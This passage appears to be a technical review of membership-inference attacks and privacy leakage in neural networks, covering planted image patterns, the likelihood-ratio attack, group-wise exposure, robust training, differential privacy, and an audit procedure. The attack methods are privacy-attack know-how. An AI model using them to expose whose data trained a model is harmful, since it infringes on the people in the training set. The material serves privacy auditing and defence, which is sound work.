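With the strongest noise pattern, the score rose significantly as the number of planted images increased from zero to three, on all three datasets and for both target classes tested. In some cases one image in 60,000 was enough. Networks learned noise covering the whole image more easily than a small mark. Patterns that changed the image more had higher average scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Accuracy on ordinary test images did not reveal that the networks had learned these patterns, since it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for every MNIST network.

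Only fully connected networks, such as the original Coloured MNIST network, learned a small mark from fewer than 100 images. A few images with a natural pattern can also influence a network. In nine trials on NICO++ photographs, Yang and colleagues let one kind of surroundings, such as autumn scenery, appear with only one class of object. Ten such photographs significantly changed the network's predictions in five of the trials.

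A learned pattern can reveal information about the training data. Yang and colleagues cite a face classifier whose training set had a picture of Tony Blair against a pink background. The classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for anyone against a pink background, so an outsider could infer that the training set included such a picture.

They also ran a membership attack. They split each dataset into four equal parts, using two to train and test a target model and two to train and test a shadow model that imitates it. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish examples the shadow model was trained on from those it wasn't, using the model's outputs and whether its prediction was correct, and then applied the classifier to the target model. When few images had the pattern, the attack was generally more accurate on those images than on all images.

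This comparison is weaker than it looks because the pattern was added only to the target's training images, so every planted image was a member. An attack that always guesses "member" would score 100% on them and 50% overall. This imbalance does not explain why the difference appeared mainly when the pattern was rare, but a firm conclusion requires held-out images with the same pattern. Those images would also help distinguish leakage about whether the training data contained the pattern from leakage about which images were in it. A network that is confident about every zero with the pattern reveals that some such image was in the training data, but not which one.

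Two remedies helped. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random noise added to the inputs both lowered the spurious score at little cost in accuracy, although neither removed the effect. A linear model in the same paper suggests why. When a small share γ of the target class carries the pattern, adding the pattern to an input changes the model's output by about

(γ/2) · s²/(σ_s² + λ) · (σ_c² + λ)/(σ_c² + λ + c²).

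Here s and c are the sizes of the pattern and the core feature, σ_s² and σ_c² are the amounts of noise in each, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. (The printed approximation has s² instead of c² at the end, but the paper's own equations give c².) If the pattern always looks the same, σ_s² is near zero, so even a tiny γ has a large effect. Adding input noise, which raises σ_s², or increasing λ makes the middle factor smaller.

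Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, made little difference. Two methods for deleting data from a trained model also left the spurious score almost unchanged. One continued training for 70 passes without the planted images, and the other estimated mathematically what the model would have been without them. A company that used either method to meet a deletion request could therefore leave a trace of the deleted images in its model.

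### The likelihood-ratio attack

Detecting a few exposed examples requires an attack that judges each one by its own standard. The usual choice is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random training sets from a pool of data, so that each example is in half of them. Train a shadow model on each set, in the same way as the target model.
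2. For a given example, record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and convert it to φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The raw probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, whereas φ roughly follows a normal distribution.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models trained on the example ("in") and another to the values from the other models ("out").
4. Compute φ for the target model, and divide its probability density under "in" by its density under "out".
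5. Guess "member" if this ratio is above a threshold.

Two images from Coloured MNIST show the advantage over a single loss threshold. Suppose the target model gives each image's label a probability of 0.9, so φ is 2.2 for both. The first image's label matches neither its shape nor its colour. An ordinary model not trained on this image gives the label a probability of about 0.06, so the image's "out" distribution is centred on −2.8. Suppose its "in" distribution is centred on 2.2. The second image's label matches both its shape and its colour, and its distributions are centred on 2.8 ("out") and 3.2 ("in"). If all the standard deviations are 1, the ratio is about 300,000 for the first image and 0.75 for the second. Although the losses are identical, the first image is almost certainly a member and the second is slightly more likely not to be.

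Early attacks used one threshold for all examples, and *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that calibrating it for each example makes attacks much stronger. Training the shadow models takes most of the compute, but the same set can be used for every example in the pool. An "offline" version needs less compute because it trains only "out" models, then checks whether the target model's confidence is unusually high for a non-member. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it detected at most 20% fewer members than the full version with the same number of shadow models.

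### Counting detections at a low false positive rate

Carlini and colleagues also recommend judging an attack by its true positive rate when the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. An attacker who wants to name individuals needs a few reliable guesses, and average accuracy doesn't show whether the attack produces any.

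Their example is a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. An attack with a single loss threshold was 60% accurate on average, but it was useful only for recognising non-members. The 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest losses, which should be the most likely members, were members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack detected no members. In a comparison on the same dataset, an older attack with an average accuracy of only 53.5% detected 2.2% of members at that rate, and LiRA detected 8.4%.

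Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations when members are rare. If a share π of the candidates are members, the share of flagged examples that really are members, called precision, is

π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, made the test harder for the attacker by setting thresholds on shadow models alone, since a real attacker doesn't know the target's members. On a well-regularised CIFAR-10 network, with a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%, average precision was 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when a hundredth were.

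They also found that ordinary good training practice weakens the attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected 10.3% of CIFAR-10 members with the original training method, 2.7% with stronger regularisation, and 0.5% when the network was also pretrained on other images. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. The original networks had a test loss 71 times their training loss, although training and test accuracy differed by only six points. This loss ratio closely tracked LiRA's success, so it is an easily computed warning sign.

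### Leakage by group

In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) applied LiRA separately to the groups within five datasets. In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group is a combination of label and spurious feature. MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which negation tends to occur with contradiction. CivilComments contains online comments that mention different social groups, and the task is to detect toxic ones. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of land use in five world regions. The image networks were pretrained on ImageNet and the text networks were versions of BERT. The attack used 32 shadow models for Waterbirds and CelebA and 16 for each of the other datasets.

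The table gives the percentage of members detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%, except for the two Waterbirds group figures, which use a false positive rate of about 3%. The last two columns describe the most exposed group.

| Dataset | All members | Least exposed group | Most exposed group | Members in it | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 3.1 | 30.9 | 28 | 85.8 |
| CelebA | 0.8 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 693 | 80.5 |
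| MultiNLI | 6.0 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 498 | 83.7 |
| CivilComments | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 304 | 50.7 |
| FMoW | 6.5 | 4.6 | 7.5 | 17,408 | 85.1 |

The most exposed group in Waterbirds is waterbirds on land. The full training set has 56 of them, and each model trained on half. With 28 non-members, a single mistake gives a false positive rate of 3.6%, so the comparison can't use a rate of 0.1%. The attack found 30.9% of the group's members, or about nine birds, but did no better than guessing on landbirds on land. The AUC over the whole dataset was 55.4%, so an auditor looking only at that figure would have seen little reason for concern.

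However, a false positive rate of 3% is too high to be confident that a flagged example is a member. The precision for waterbirds on land is 91% if half of the candidates are members, but only 9% if one in a hundred is. The group is clearly more exposed than the others, but this experiment can't show whether an attacker could identify its members reliably.

Whole-dataset scores can also rank attacks in the wrong order. The TrajMIA attack had an AUC of 74.7% on the whole Waterbirds dataset, compared with 55.4% for LiRA, but it detected only 14.6% of the waterbirds on land.

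The evidence is weaker for the text datasets. On CivilComments, the most exposed group's detection rate is 0.4%, or about one comment in 304, and its AUC is indistinguishable from 50%. On MultiNLI, the most exposed group is neutral sentence pairs with negation, but several larger groups have detection rates of 6% to 7%.

### The satellite images

FMoW does not fit the pattern. Its spurious correlation involves African images, many of which show single-unit housing. LiRA detected 6.3% of them, compared with 7.5% of European images. These similar rates do not show that leakage was low. The networks classified 92% of training images correctly but only 51% of test images, so they had probably memorised images from every region.

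Zhang and colleagues then merged the 62 classes into 16, and then into 4. Average leakage fell as the task became easier, but detection of African images stayed at about 6%, which created a gap between them and the rest. They suggest that the network learns fewer features for a simpler task, while its features for the African images hardly change. With four classes, three combinations of features accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal representation, while the full task required 25 combinations. The result is based on about 790 African images per model, and the standard error on the full task was 1.8 points. Still, it is a reason to expect larger differences between groups on a two-class dataset like Coloured MNIST than on one with many classes.

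### Robust training and differential privacy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether two methods that improve accuracy on minority groups, group DRO and last-layer retraining, also protect those groups. Last-layer retraining keeps the features of an ERM network and refits only its final layer on a subset of the training data in which all groups are the same size. The table gives percentages for the worst or most exposed group, at the same false positive rates as before.

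| Dataset | Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 50.2 | 34.3 | 30.9 |
| | Group DRO | 93.7 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 85.8 | 77.7 | 33.2 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.8 | 42.7 | 4.6 |
| | Group DRO | 91.8 | 86.1 | 4.6 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 89.5 | 84.0 | 4.8 |

Worst-group test accuracy more than doubled on Waterbirds and about doubled on CelebA, but detection did not fall. The differences in the last column are within the margin of error. The attack used ERM shadow models against all three kinds of target. An attacker who trained shadow models with the target's own method might do better, so the figures for the robust methods may be too low.

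Differential privacy gave mixed results. On CelebA, a stricter guarantee could reduce detection in the most exposed group, but it also lowered accuracy. On Waterbirds, detection hardly changed between ε = 1 and ε = 128. The Waterbirds networks started from random weights because ImageNet contains some of the same bird photographs, so pretraining on it would have invalidated the guarantee.

The definition of differential privacy helps to interpret this. It implies that, for every example,

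TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

This limit applies to minority groups too. At a false positive rate of 3%, it caps the detection rate at about 8% for ε = 1 and 22% for ε = 2, but it does not restrict the detection rate for ε = 8 or more. If the guarantee was valid, a flat result on Waterbirds therefore cannot mean that a network with ε = 1 was as exposed as the ordinary one. The attack again used shadow models trained without privacy, so it may also have missed some leakage at larger values of ε.

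### How a network memorises a useless feature

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) offers a theory for a simpler case, where the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. For example, each training image might contain a digit inside a different frame of random noise. The frame doesn't help the model classify new digits. But if the digit in a training image is blacked out and the model's output still tends to match its label, the model has memorised which frame went with which label.

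The theory covers regression on a fixed set of features large enough to fit every training label exactly. Its two main quantities concern a training image z₁ with label g₁.

- **Stability** is the change in the model's output on an input z when z₁ joins the training set: S(z) = f(z) − f₋₁(z), where f₋₁ is the model trained without z₁. A small value means a stable model.
- **Feature alignment**, F(z, z₁), is the similarity between z and z₁ in the model's feature space, counting only what the other training images do not already cover. It equals 1 when z is z₁ itself.

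Bombari and Mondelli prove that S(z) = F(z, z₁) · S(z₁). Adding an image therefore changes the output on other inputs in proportion to their alignment with it. For the frame alone, written z₁ˢ, they show that in two standard models the alignment is close to a constant γ. (This γ is unrelated to the share of planted images above.) Since the model fits g₁ exactly, S(z₁) equals g₁ − f₋₁(z₁), the error that the model would make on the image if it had not trained on it. Hence

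f(z₁ˢ) = f₋₁(z₁ˢ) + γ · (g₁ − f₋₁(z₁)).

The first term cannot contain any information about g₁, so memorisation has to come from the second. If R is the mean squared error on new data, it follows that

Cov(f(z₁ˢ), g₁) ≤ γ · √R · √Var(g₁).

A model that predicts new data well therefore has little room to memorise frames. The constant γ depends on the share α of the input that the frame takes up, and on the network's activation function, the non-linear function that each hidden unit applies. For a linearised two-layer network,

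γ = α · Σ μ_l² α^l / Σ μ_l², with both sums starting at l = 1,

where the numbers μ_l describe the shape of the activation function's derivative. If only μ₁ matters, γ is α². If only μ₇ matters, γ is α⁸. For a frame that fills half of the input, these values are 0.25 and 0.004, so the choice of activation function can make a large difference.

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. With more training images, test accuracy rose and the model recovered fewer labels from the frames alone. Bombari and Mondelli saw the same trend in ordinary convolutional networks. The proofs do not cover those networks or Coloured MNIST, where colour is correlated with the label and thousands of images share each colour.

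### Why better accuracy can leave leakage unchanged

The theory suggests why minority groups are exposed. A network trained without a particular waterbird on land would probably misclassify it, so adding the image changes the output on it a lot. Zhang and colleagues measured this change with a memorisation score from LiRA,

|μ_in − μ_out| / (σ_in + σ_out),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the "in" and "out" distributions. Minority groups had higher scores on average, except on FMoW.

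Group DRO raised accuracy on training images of waterbirds on land from half, under ERM, to 94%. Accuracy on non-members rose by about the same amount, so the gap between members and non-members stayed at about 16 points. By the same reasoning, group DRO should reduce leakage because it makes fewer errors on new images from this group, but the theory assumes a model that fits every training label, which the ERM networks did not.

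Suppose φ for a waterbird on land averages −1 when the image is not in the training data and 3 when it is, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The model then classifies a new image of this kind correctly 31% of the time. If robust training adds 2 to both averages, the rate rises to 69%, but the memorisation score is still 1 and LiRA detects the same number of members. Accuracy on new images rises because the "out" distribution moves up, but leakage depends on the distance between the "out" and "in" distributions, which stays the same.

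On CelebA, the accuracy gap shrank from 20 points to under 6 without any fall in detection, so the gap does not fully explain the result. Zhang and colleagues point out that last-layer retraining does not change the earlier layers, where much of the memorisation may lie. They also found that group DRO and ERM learned very similar features, and that group DRO had even higher memorisation scores for the minority groups.

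These results are compatible with the claim by Tople and colleagues that causal models leak less, because the two studies differ in both their measurements and their models. The attack on Coloured MNIST could succeed by detecting the non-members' reversed colours. In the group-by-group tests, members and non-members came from the same group, so reliance on the background could not separate them. Tople and colleagues reported the average accuracy of an attack on confidence scores, which 28 exposed images out of 2,397 would hardly change. Their theorems apply to models that use only known causes and have plenty of training data, whereas group DRO and last-layer retraining produce networks that still contain background features and have only a few dozen examples of the smallest group.

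### Auditing a coloured dataset group by group

On Coloured MNIST, the groups that matter for privacy depend on whether shape and colour match the final label. The table shows which labels a model must memorise if it relies on only one feature. The last column assumes a pool of 50,000 images, with half held out of each model's training set.

| Group | Share of images | Colour rule must memorise | Shape rule must memorise | Non-members |
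|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both match | 63.75% | No | No | 15,900 |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% | Yes | No | 2,800 |
| Only colour matches | 21.25% | No | Yes | 5,300 |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | Yes | Yes | 940 |

A method that replaces colour with shape may therefore move leakage from one group to another. Images where only shape matches should become safer, and images where only colour matches may become more exposed. An average over all groups could miss both changes. An audit can proceed as follows:

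1. Prepare the pool as for a membership test with matched non-members, and use the saved outcomes of both coin flips to sort the images into the four groups.
2. To test rare patterns as well, add a mark to six images of one class. About three will be in each model's training set, and the others will serve as non-members with the same mark.
3. Train at least 64 models, each on a random half of every group, so that each image is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets, which is affordable with networks this small. Repeat this for every method under test, including ERM and the greyscale oracle, so that each target has shadow models trained in the same way.
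4. Compare test loss with training loss in each group. A high ratio in one group is an early warning, but a low one doesn't replace the attack.
5. Treat each model in turn as the target and the others as its shadow models, and run LiRA on every image. Set the threshold from the shadow models only.
6. For each group, report the number of members detected and the number of false positives, along with the rates. A false positive rate of 0.1% means about 16 mistakes per model in the largest group but only one in the smallest, where 1% is a more realistic target. The six marked images give usable rates only when pooled over all the models.
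7. Give each group's accuracy on held-out images next to its detection rate, with the spread across models. Add the precision for a plausible share of members, such as 1% or 10%.
8. Repeat the attack with shadow models of a different architecture. On Waterbirds, Zhang and colleagues tried all 64 pairings of eight architectures and found that the strongest attack did not always come from shadow models of the target's own type.

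The audit should report rates for groups rather than a list of exposed images. Jebreel and colleagues found that the images LiRA flags at very low false positive rates vary greatly from one training run to the next, while rankings by likelihood ratio are more stable. An auditor who needs to know which images to protect should average the ranking over several complete runs.
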